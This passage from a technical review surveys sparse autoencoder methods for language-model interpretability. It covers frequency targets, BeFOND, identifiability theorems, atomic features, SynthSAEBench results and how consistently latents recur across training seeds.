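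These comparisons include only the top 0.3 or 0.05 percent of latents, about 200 or 33 out of 66,000. Latents were ranked by either their highest score or their highest Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a latent's strongest activation and its mean. In GBA's dictionary, latents with high Z-scores also tended to be more consistent, so ranking by Z-score selects some of the most consistent ones. How well GBA reproduces an ordinary latent remains unknown.

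### What the recovery theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their method finds every true feature. The proof needs several conditions on the data and the SAE:

- Each input is a sum of at most a small fixed number of features with positive strengths.
- The features' directions are random, which puts them nearly at right angles in a large space.
- Two features seldom occur together. Of the inputs containing one feature, the share that also contains any particular other one must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.
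- All features occur about equally often, and each is reasonably strong on a fair share of the inputs that contain it.
- The SAE has enough latents, and their common offset lies in a suitable range.

Under these conditions, with high probability, every feature has at least one latent pointing almost exactly along it after a fixed number of training steps.

The simplified method has only one group, and its offset never changes, so the theorem does not cover a bias that adapts during training. Chen and colleagues justify the fixed offset by showing that the scores stay close to normally distributed for the few steps the theorem needs, so a fixed offset implies a fixed firing frequency. For example, a latent with an offset of −2.33 standard deviations fires on 1 percent of inputs.

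The proof also makes the SAE's output so small that the latents don't influence one another. Each latent then has to find its feature through lucky initialization, so the proof needs far more latents than the simulations did. For inputs with three equally strong features and a firing frequency of 0.01, the bound requires a million latents per feature, while the simulations needed no more than about three per feature. In ordinary training, once one latent represents a feature, the remaining error no longer contains it, so other latents learn something else. The theorem leaves out this interaction, although the success of the simulations probably depends on it.

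### Which features a target favors

The permitted range of offsets implies that a latent's firing frequency p should lie roughly between f and √f, where f is the fraction of inputs on which its feature occurs. The upper limit is tighter if the space has few dimensions. Chen and colleagues infer that each group of latents mostly learns features suited to its own ceiling. In a later version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) call this "neuron resonance" and describe it as a match between how often a latent fires and how often its feature occurs.

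The match is loose, because a feature that appears in one input in 10,000 could suit a latent that fires anywhere from once in 10,000 inputs to once in 100. Five of the ten default ceilings fall in that range. The theorem also assumes that all features are about equally common, so it can't show that groups with different ceilings separate common features from rare ones.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in a simulation, using data generated from 384 features in 100 dimensions, with half of the features rarer than the rest. With a single target, recovery dropped sharply once the rare half occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common half. With several groups, the SAE still recovered a good part of the rare half when the ratio was below 0.1. When the halves differed in strength instead of frequency, using groups made no clear difference. Varied targets therefore seem to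 help with the problem they were designed for, at least on synthetic data.

### Estimating frequencies from the data

BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, replaces the target with a prior probability πᵢ, the SAE's estimate of how likely latent i is to be active before it sees the input. It has no encoder. For each input it keeps a belief rᵢ between 0 and 1 that latent i is present, and it revises all the beliefs together over several rounds. If the prior stays fixed and the noise has variance 1, the beliefs settle where

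log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)) = log(πᵢ/(1 − πᵢ)) + (dᵢ · x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)rⱼ)/β

The sum runs over the other latents, and β sets how strongly the prior limits the belief. The part in parentheses has the same form as SAILnet's equation for a unit's activity, except that the last term, the inhibition, comes from the overlap between decoder directions, so the model doesn't have to learn it separately.

This competition lets evidence for one latent count against another. In an example from Vafaii and colleagues, rain wets both the lawn and the roof, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10 percent. The lawn is equally wet in both columns below, and only the roof differs.

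| Method | Roof halfway between dry and wet | Roof wet |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | Rain 29%, sprinkler 29% | Rain 96%, sprinkler 3% |
| BeFOND with a fixed prior | Rain 23%, sprinkler 23% | Rain 97%, sprinkler 2% |
| Best encoder with one direction per latent | Rain 22%, sprinkler 14% | Rain 96%, sprinkler 6% |

A wet roof suggests that it rained, which explains the wet lawn and makes it unlikely that the sprinkler was on. Vafaii and colleagues proved that if a latent's direction partly overlaps another's, a score computed from a single direction, as in most SAEs, can't give the exact probability on every input. The proof doesn't cover TopK, because whether a latent fires there also depends on the other latents' scores.

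The prior acts as a threshold. With β at 1, a latent needs evidence of 4.6 to reach a belief of one half if its prior is 1 in 100, and 6.9 if its prior is 1 in 1,000. During training, the prior moves toward the latent's average belief:

πᵢ ← πᵢ + η(average of rᵢ − πᵢ)

This works in the opposite direction from homeostasis, because a latent that fires less than expected gets a lower prior and therefore a higher threshold. Vafaii and colleagues use the word "homeostatic" for a different effect, the pull of a belief back toward its reference while the model processes an input.

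Two things limit the feedback. First, after each round, the current beliefs replace the prior as the reference, so the learned prior mainly affects where inference starts. Second, the experimenters partly set the prior themselves by bounding it. In a run with 16,384 latents, they set a floor of 1 in 100,000 for each latent and a ceiling of 0.0003 on the average over all latents. That ceiling corresponds to about 5 active latents per input, whereas the trained SAE had about 36, so the learned prior was, on average, well below the actual firing rates.

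### Equal learning rates for rare and common features

Under the ordinary update, a rare feature's latent gets a small average correction. Suppose a latent stands alone and its feature is active on a fraction ρ of inputs. After training for a time t, the remaining fraction of the error in its direction is

e^(−ηρt) with the ordinary update

e^(−ηt) if training divides the correction by ρ

Under the first formula, a feature found on 1 input in 10,000 takes a thousand times as long to learn as one found on 1 in 10, while under the second both take the same time. BeFOND's decoder update uses a version of the second formula that handles many latents at once. It divides by a matrix that records how often each latent, and each pair of latents, should be active according to the reference beliefs.

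Vafaii and colleagues proved that every error in the decoder then shrinks at the same rate if the matrix equals the corresponding one for the final beliefs. This requires the pairs of latents to agree as well as each latent's frequency. If the two matrices agree only to within 20 percent, every error still shrinks at 80 percent of the full rate or faster, measured on a suitable scale.

Adam, the optimizer used to train most SAEs, already makes part of this correction. In the benchmark Vafaii and colleagues used, the most common feature occurs 800 times as often as the rarest, and under the ordinary update the slowest direction is learned at least 800 times more slowly than the fastest. For Adam, an idealized calculation that assumes the codes are already known gives a minimum ratio of about 28. The matched update reduces the ratio to 1.

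The theorem covers one batch with its beliefs held fixed, and training converges to the decoder that best fits those beliefs. If the beliefs are wrong, training reaches the wrong decoder just as quickly. Equal rates also don't give rare features more examples. In a batch of 2,048 inputs, a feature that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 inputs appears about once on average and is missing from more than a third of batches. On those batches, the best-fitting direction for its latent is determined only by weak, mistaken beliefs that the feature is present. Small steps can average out this noise, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

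### BeFOND on synthetic data

Vafaii and colleagues tested the method on data from *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 latents for 16,384 true features. In the table, alignment measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones, and 1 is a perfect match. The F1 score measures how well latents detect the rarest quarter of the features. For the "improved" rows, they added measures against dead latents and adjusted L0 and the learning rate.

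| Method | Alignment | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.73 | 570 |
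| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | Fewer than 1 |

BeFOND did best on both measures, but the improved rows show that part of its lead over the standard methods came from those methods' default settings. Each improved row comes from a single run, while the other rows are averages of three.

The improved BatchTopK also imposes a firing frequency. For the first 90 percent of training, a rule called MinFire reserves a place in every batch for each latent's strongest positive activation and fills the rest of the budget as usual. With batches of 1,024 inputs, any latent with a positive score fires at least once per batch, or on about 0.1 percent of inputs. This is a real floor, unlike GBA's, and it is twice the frequency of the rarest features in the data. A latent for such a feature would have to fire on some inputs that don't contain it. That may be why the improved SAE still scores only 0.59 on rare features,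 but it differs from the plain one in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate MinFire's effect.

Further experiments tested parts of BeFOND separately and showed that letting latents suppress one another matters when feature directions overlap heavily. With 4,096 latents and the same features compressed into 256 dimensions, alignment was 0.28 when latents couldn't affect one another and 0.69 when they could suppress one another. When they could only excite one another, alignment stayed at 0.28 and nearly the whole dictionary activated.

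The evidence for the learning rule is less clear. The full method reached an alignment of 0.50 after 1,000 updates, higher than two versions with ordinary learning reached after 100,000. But the researchers tuned each version separately. The ceiling on the average prior was 0.0002 in the full method and 0.001 and 0.01 in the other two, and the strength of the prior, the learning rate and the limit on decoder length also varied. The full method learned much faster, but some of the gain may come from these settings rather than the learning rule.

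### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

On a language model, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several other SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens and up to 524,288 latents. They first whitened the activations, which gives all directions equal variance. With only the best latent for each task, the largest BeFOND dictionary averaged 78.9 percent accuracy over 113 text classification tasks, compared with 77.4 percent for a Matryoshka SAE and 77.3 percent for BatchTopK. With five latents per task, the gap almost disappeared.

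The difference was larger on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering the others. BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK 0.748. BeFOND also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other methods improved little beyond 65,000 latents.

After training on about 6 million tokens, BeFOND matched the single-latent accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE of the same size that had trained on 8 billion. The comparison slightly favors BeFOND, because its whitening used statistics from 500 million tokens and the Gemma Scope SAE was trained on unwhitened activations. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to train on the same number of tokens.

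The claim that BeFOND finds more rare features depends on the synthetic data, because none of these tests measures whether it found more of Gemma's rare concepts. The classification tasks and RAVEL use attributes that people chose to label, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens is unlikely to be among them.

### How imposed and learned frequencies go wrong

An exact target can force a latent to mix two causes, as in the earlier example with causes on 9 and 1 percent of inputs. A ceiling can instead restrict a latent to part of one concept. Suppose a latent for a concept found on 9 percent of tokens belongs to GBA's fifth group, whose ceiling is about 1.3 percent. Unless the latent's offset reaches −1 first, the rule raises its threshold until it fires on only the strongest seventh of the concept's occurrences. The remaining occurrences go unrepresented or are represented by other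 latents, and seven latents with that ceiling could together cover the concept. Each would have convincing top-activating examples but might get a label narrower than the concept.

A learned frequency doesn't force this kind of splitting, because it adapts to how often the latent fires. But if a latent merges two concepts, its prior approaches their combined frequency, and that number doesn't reveal the merger. A ceiling below the combined frequency would at least push such a latent to change, though it might just stop firing on the weaker occurrences of both concepts.

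### Has a target shaped the inventory?

One of the GBA latents that Chen and colleagues describe fires just before the model outputs the word "class" in code. How often it fires could reflect how often such places occur in the text, or the ceiling on its group. One could test this by training a second SAE from the same starting point on the same text with all the ceilings lowered tenfold, matching the latents of the two runs, and measuring how many more of them changed than when only the seed changes. If the ceilings shaped the set of latents the SAE learned, common concepts should split into narrower latents and many frequencies should cluster just below the new limits. Matched latents should fire about as often in both runs if the ceilings had no such effect.

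A check that takes less compute could use existing runs. If a concept appears with several seeds, each run has a latent for it in one of ten groups. If latents are as selective as Chen and colleagues suggest, the concept's latents should be in the same group or neighboring groups across runs. If they are in distant groups, how often each one fires would show whether the ceiling limited its firing rate.

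On Qwen, Chen and colleagues varied the ceilings but compared only reconstruction and the share of active latents. They also report that the latents with the highest Z-scores mostly fire on about 1 percent of tokens. That rate is the midpoint of the default ceilings on a logarithmic scale, so it could come from the code or from the settings. Their TopK results don't show which, because they counted every positive score as a firing, including those that the top-k selection then discarded.

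The simulation with rare and common features comes closest to the full test. The data stayed the same, and changing from one target to several recovered missing features. Vafaii and colleagues ran a similar sweep on synthetic data, training 72 SAEs with different values of β and ceilings on the average prior. Several of the looser ceilings gave the same results because the learned prior never reached them. A stronger pull toward the prior reduced the number of active latents and, at the higher settings, the number of features recovered.

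## When the true features can be recovered: theory and synthetic data

In simulations like these, experimenters can compare the features an SAE learns with the true ones because they chose the true ones. The comparison is fair only if the data determine the features. If two dictionaries describe the same activations equally well, training on those activations can't reveal which one produced them. Researchers call features identifiable when the data allow only one dictionary, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the directions, or doubling a direction's length and halving its feature activations.

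### Two dictionaries for the same data

Suppose two concepts, p and q, have perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input contains both with strengths between 1 and 2. Another dictionary has directions p′, along (2, 1), and q′, along (1, 2), also of length 1. All the inputs lie between p′ and q′, so this dictionary reconstructs them perfectly too. The table gives the activations required to reconstruct two such inputs, and a third that doesn't occur in the data, from p′ and q′.

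| Amounts of p and q | Activations of p′ and q′ |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.24 and 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.49 and −0.75 |

Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two dictionaries, and an L1 penalty would favor the wrong one, because the activations of p′ and q′ add up to only about three quarters of the total for the true features. Inputs with p alone would rule out p′ and q′, because reconstructing them would require a negative activation, which most SAEs don't allow. Whether the true features can be identified therefore depends on which combinations of features occur in the data, as well as on their directions.

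*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument that activations alone don't determine the features. If the activations are Az, with dictionary A and feature strengths z, then the dictionary AM with strengths M⁻¹z produces the same activations for any invertible matrix M. Most of these alternatives need many features per input, so requiring sparsity rules them out.

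Even if the dictionary is known, an input may have several sparse codes when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions. A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than 2m, an input has at most one exact code with m or fewer active latents, because subtracting one such code from another would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which the spark rules out.

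Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a spark of 3, so this rule guarantees a unique code only when one concept is present. The rule is stricter than necessary for an SAE that doesn't allow negative activations. Activations of 1 on two of the directions produce the same vector as −1 on the third, but such an SAE can represent that vector only the first way.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a related result for TopK SAEs: with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error, the learned features are unique up to order and scale. Real SAEs always leave some error, so theorists often use a condition that tolerates it, the restricted isometry property:

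(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the dictionary and z is any sufficiently sparse code. The condition keeps different codes from producing nearly the same vector. A large dictionary has too many combinations of latents to check, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires the condition only for combinations that the trained SAE uses. The paper proves that the codes are then nearly identifiable, provided the latents also occur in varied enough combinations. It also proves that learning the same dictionary every time does not guarantee the same codes, because for some dictionaries two equally accurate encoders can activate different latents on the same input.

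### A definition that permits splitting

Chen and colleagues use a definition of identifiability that allows for an SAE having several latents for one concept, which a stricter definition would count as a different dictionary. They write the data as X = HV, where each of the n rows of V is a feature's direction and H contains the features' strengths. The pair (H, V) is ε-identifiable within a class of possible answers if, for every other pair in the class that produces the same X, that pair's features can be sorted into n groups so that a nonnegative weighted sum of each group has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with the matching feature in V.

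If every group has one member, the two dictionaries are nearly the same. Larger groups represent split features, and their members can differ substantially from the original feature. For example, two perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to a feature, have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, but their sum points exactly along it.

Chen and colleagues proved that features are identifiable in this sense under conditions much like those of their recovery theorem for Group Bias Adaptation. The new result doesn't depend on a training method or on knowing the number of features. But the alternative dictionaries must also meet the conditions, including that features lie nearly at right angles. This excludes a dictionary that splits apostrophes into several nearly parallel latents, so the theorem is less informative about ordinary feature splitting than the definition suggests.

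The requirement that co-occurrence stay far below 1/√n is also strict. Chen and colleagues tested it with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 6 percent, and the share of features their SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that value. With 16,384 features, 1/√n is 0.8 percent. Co-occurrence in a language model almost certainly exceeds that, since a feature for English text would be active alongside nearly every feature for an English word.

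### Recovery under extreme sparsity

Even if the data determine a unique dictionary, minimizing the SAE's loss may not recover it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple SAE that uses each direction for both detecting and writing, has no offsets, and minimizes only reconstruction error. The paper assumes that the features are independent and equally common, and that no two directions have a positive dot product. As the features become extremely rare, the true dictionary becomes the best solution, and it is the only best solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

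Under these conditions, an input that contains any feature almost always contains just one, so no other feature interferes with it. When an input contains several, the SAE can get their strengths wrong even if its directions are right. Cui and colleagues give an example with three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart and whose strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's scores for them are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so it detects only the first concept, at a strength of 0.3.

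Part of that error is unavoidable. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector, and a method that searched for the best code would report those strengths. The rest of the error comes from the SAE's one-step encoder.

Interference can also change which concept looks strongest. In another of their examples, two concepts of strength 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions and partly cancel, leaving 0.2. A third concept has a direction to itself, so it keeps its strength of 0.5 and appears strongest. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in the neurons that mix the most concepts, which made latents more interpretable in their experiments.

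The theorem's assumption about dot products restricts where it applies even more than its sparsity requirement does. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions if no two of them have a positive dot product. In 768 dimensions that is 1,536 directions, far fewer than the number of concepts researchers usually look for.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if it minimizes reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, assuming an ideal encoder. The conditions don't depend on any assumption about how the data arose.

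For two latents, the condition uses the value of (z₂ − m)/m on each input where latent 1 is off. Here z₂ is latent 2's activation and m is its average over all inputs, so the value is −1 when latent 2 is also off. The negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie between the lowest and highest of these values. With more latents, a similar condition applies to all of them jointly.

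Suppose latent 1 detects dogs and latent 2 detects Labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the Labrador latent is off too, so the only value is −1. Then c must be 1 and the two directions must be identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both latents. If latent 1 instead detects only dogs that aren't Labradors, as happens with absorption, the Labrador latent can fire while latent 1 is off. If its average activation is 0.02 and its maximum is 1, the values run from −1 to 49, and the condition allows any angle.

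Very large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that the L1 penalty favors a separate latent for each combination of concepts, even if a small set of concepts generated all the data. If two latents with perpendicular directions have activations of 3 and 4, the penalty applies to a total of 7. A single latent that points along the sum of their contributions needs an activation of only 5. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary therefore has one latent for every distinct direction in which the inputs lie, except for inputs so weak that reconstructing them would add more penalty than it removes error.

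Dorrell found no violations of the two-latent condition among 3,700 frequently active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, but did find violations when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia, or computer code. In code, for example, one latent fired on indentation in general, and another, which represented islands and beaches in the training text, fired only on nested indentation.

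Passing the test is evidence that the SAE is close to an optimum of its loss on its training text. It doesn't show whether the language model has separate concepts for dogs and Labradors, because the L1 penalty would break up such a pair in either case.

### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features with positive strengths, drawn from a dictionary of M directions. They also assume that different sparse codes produce different activation vectors, and that the inputs cover all combinations of K features with varied strengths.

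Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of M directions can reproduce every vector exactly with K or fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2K features for some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the original features atomic for this reason. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that also use K features at a time.

Their informal example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person sees a tree alone and has to describe it as a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". That takes as many words as having separate ones for "tree" and "sidewalk", which would also be more useful elsewhere.

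Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so Peng and colleagues also proved a result for dictionaries that are too small. If the SAE has m latents, allows K of them to fire, and comes close enough to the lowest possible loss, it recovers every feature whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of the frequencies of all but the m most common features)

for some constant C. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

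The guarantee can be very weak. In SynthSAEBench, each of the 16,384 features occurs in at least about 1 in 2,000 inputs. With 4,096 latents, the frequencies of the other 12,288 features add up to at least 6, while the most common feature's frequency is only about 0.4. The theorem would guarantee nothing unless C were below 0.07. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and SAEs in their simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

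Another theorem covers hierarchies and predicts that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire for both the general and the specific feature. This seems to contradict Dorrell, but the two papers use different sparsity rules. An L1 penalty falls with every reduction in activation, whereas a budget of K gives no benefit for staying below K.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, which prevents absorption. If "dog" has strength 1 and "Labrador" has strength 3, a dictionary with the entries "dog" and "dog plus Labrador" would need an activation of −2 for the first and 3 for the second.

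Three predictions were tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, usually gave almost no matches and never more than 15 percent.

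The third prediction was that general latents lost to splitting would return in larger dictionaries. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words beginning with each of three longer prefixes.

| Number of latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent returned in the largest SAEs, but these also had 128 active latents instead of 32. When the smaller SAEs also had 128, the dip disappeared. A tight sparsity limit may therefore have caused the splitting, regardless of dictionary size.

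The predictions could have failed, so this is better evidence than a theorem alone, but it isn't specific to atomic features. Any frequent pattern in the texts could produce similar latents in several SAEs, and principal components are a weak comparison because they must be perpendicular and change easily with the data. A stronger test would count the matches on artificial activations that have the same broad statistics but no atomic features.

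### Concepts that are not single directions

All of these theorems treat a concept as a direction with a strength. Hindupur and colleagues start from the encoder instead. ReLU and JumpReLU latents have flat boundaries, which limit the concepts they can detect. TopK latents are limited differently, because each fires in a set of wedge-shaped regions defined mainly by angle.

A test of this used clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. No straight line separated the clusters near the origin from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected an outer cluster perfectly but never exceeded an F1 score of 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster.

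Another experiment had five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU explained that much at nearly all settings.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an input's distance from learned points. It detected the inner and outer clusters perfectly. On DINOv2, a vision model, some of its latents perfectly detected a few of ten image classes, including French horns and gas pumps. These tests suit SpaDE because the concepts are mutually exclusive and each forms a cluster, whereas a language model's activations usually combine many concepts at once. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

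*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points, and some data fit both views. For example, a model might place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every day with at most two active. Seven latents, one for each day, can do it with one active. The first dictionary is smaller and the second is sparser, but we can't determine from either difference which description the model uses.

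Peng and colleagues argue that curved arrangements like this are compatible with atomic features, since correlations between the features' strengths are enough to create them. They may be right, but this compatibility also makes the theory harder to refute.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to test SAEs on data where concepts really are directions but also have some of the complications of language. The program generates each activation vector in five steps:

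1. Draw a random number for each feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between features.
2. Activate each feature whose number is above a threshold, set to give the feature its intended frequency. Frequencies range from 40 percent to 0.05 percent.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, typically between 4 and 5.
4. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the 16,384 features. A specific feature can be active only with its parent, at most one child of a parent is active, and a child's strength varies with the parent's.
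5. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add the results, along with a fixed offset.

The benchmark scores directions and detection separately. For directions, it pairs latents one-to-one with true features to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features still scores 0.71, so the average can be moderate even when latents mix features heavily. A second measure counts how many different features the latents match. For detection, the benchmark uses the F1 score to measure how well each latent's firing predicts the presence of its best-matching feature.

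Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents and L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but had poor latents. The Matryoshka SAEs' detection was worse at low L0, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly at every L0. For all five types, raising L0 reduced missed occurrences but increased false firings, as in the first-letter tests on Gemma.

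The broad pattern persisted when the correlations, frequencies, strengths or hierarchy depth changed, except that L1 SAEs had the best directions when strengths varied widely.

No SAE had an average F1 score above about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations, with the correct labels, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a single direction per feature was enough to detect them accurately. The SAEs did worse because they had no labels and too few latents, which encourages hedging.

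A method can also do well because its assumptions match how the synthetic data is generated. In SynthSAEBench, general features are at least as common as the specific ones below them, which suits the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs. Most active features also have similar strengths, which suits BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, because it treats latents as either on or off. BeFOND's high scores might fall if feature strengths varied more.

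### Replacing the encoder

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder chooses the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these two causes by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that refines the code for each input over many steps. Their synthetic data contained between 50 and 10,000 concepts. They withheld some combinations of concepts during training and then tested the methods on those combinations.

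With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size, and a classifier using FISTA's codes was about 97 percent accurate on the withheld combinations. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did little better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the SAE's directions were far from the true ones, and a better encoder can't correct that after training.

The encoder may still be responsible for the bad directions, because when it activates the wrong latents during training, the wrong directions get updated. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA during training, which tests this. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active at a time, this method's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. SAEs still scored lower, even with more data. The encoder therefore seems to matter during training, at least in small problems.

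Both approaches failed on large problems. With 5,000 concepts, the directions learned with FISTA had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, so the difficulty isn't specific to SAEs. The success with the true dictionary shows that the activations still contained enough information.

The differences were small on language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. For Gemma 2 2B, accuracy averaged 95.8 percent with FISTA, 94.6 percent with a TopK SAE, and 95.6 percent with the raw activations. These tests show that the method is practical on real activations, but they are weak evidence about where real SAEs fail, because they didn't withhold combinations of concepts and classifiers can do well without the right dictionary.

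### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails when concepts are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is reasonable for broad weaknesses, especially since Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs show the same contrast between reconstruction and latent quality on real models. Exact scores and the best L0 are less likely to transfer to real models. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they occur together, so the benchmark's settings are informed guesses.

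In most synthetic tests, the data are sums of a few fixed directions, so a good score shows only that a method can find such features when they exist. If a language model represents some concepts as curves or as combinations that can't be separated into parts, the method will still produce a list of directions, and its score on synthetic data won't reveal the mismatch.

Researchers can't compare a real SAE's latents with the true features, so Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for SAEs as agreement between independent training runs. They describe this as a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts, since two runs that learn different features can't both have recovered the true ones. But runs can also learn the same wrong features. In the earlier example with a single latent, the best direction was a mixture of concepts A and B, and every successful run would find it.

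## Testing inventories with new seeds, changed settings and untrained models

Researchers test a feature inventory by changing something that shouldn't affect it and checking which entries remain. Most often they change the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial directions. They also vary the sparsity rule or the amount of data, and some replace the trained language model with one that has random weights and therefore no learned concepts to find.

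### Matching latents across runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 500 in one run has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore pair latents across two runs by the cosine similarity of their directions, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They do this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They call the remaining latents orphans.

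A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two latents can count as shared and still differ considerably. But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance. On Pythia 160M, most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so 0.7 is a reasonable threshold there.

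The cut-off matters more when many similarities are intermediate. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of latents, but only 2 percent also passed the 0.7 cut-off. The average decoder similarity was 0.45. Whether the two dictionaries count as mostly matching or almost entirely different therefore depends on the cut-off.

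Averages have a similar problem. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose measuring consistency by matching latents one-to-one and averaging their decoder similarity, ignoring sign. A score of 0.8 could mean that every latent matches its partner at 0.8, or that half match perfectly and the other half match at 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.7, all the latents would count as shared in the first case and half of them in the second.

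The matching rule usually matters less. If one run has three near-copies of a latent and the other has one, one-to-one matching leaves two of the copies without a good partner, while nearest-neighbor matching counts all three as shared. But Paulo and Belrose found little difference between the two rules in practice, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

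### How much recurs with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M from different seeds, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and found that they shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. On Pythia, larger dictionaries and a higher k lowered the shared fraction, while longer training raised it. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of a run's latents appeared in no other run, and the trend suggested that some would remain unique no matter how many runs were added.

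Many orphans, the latents with no close match in the other run, had convincing labels. The latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words, often in other languages. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a well-labeled latent may not reappear in another run, and any single run leaves out latents that people could have interpreted.

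Runs that start from the same seed can make agreement look higher than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier project match latents between neighboring layers.

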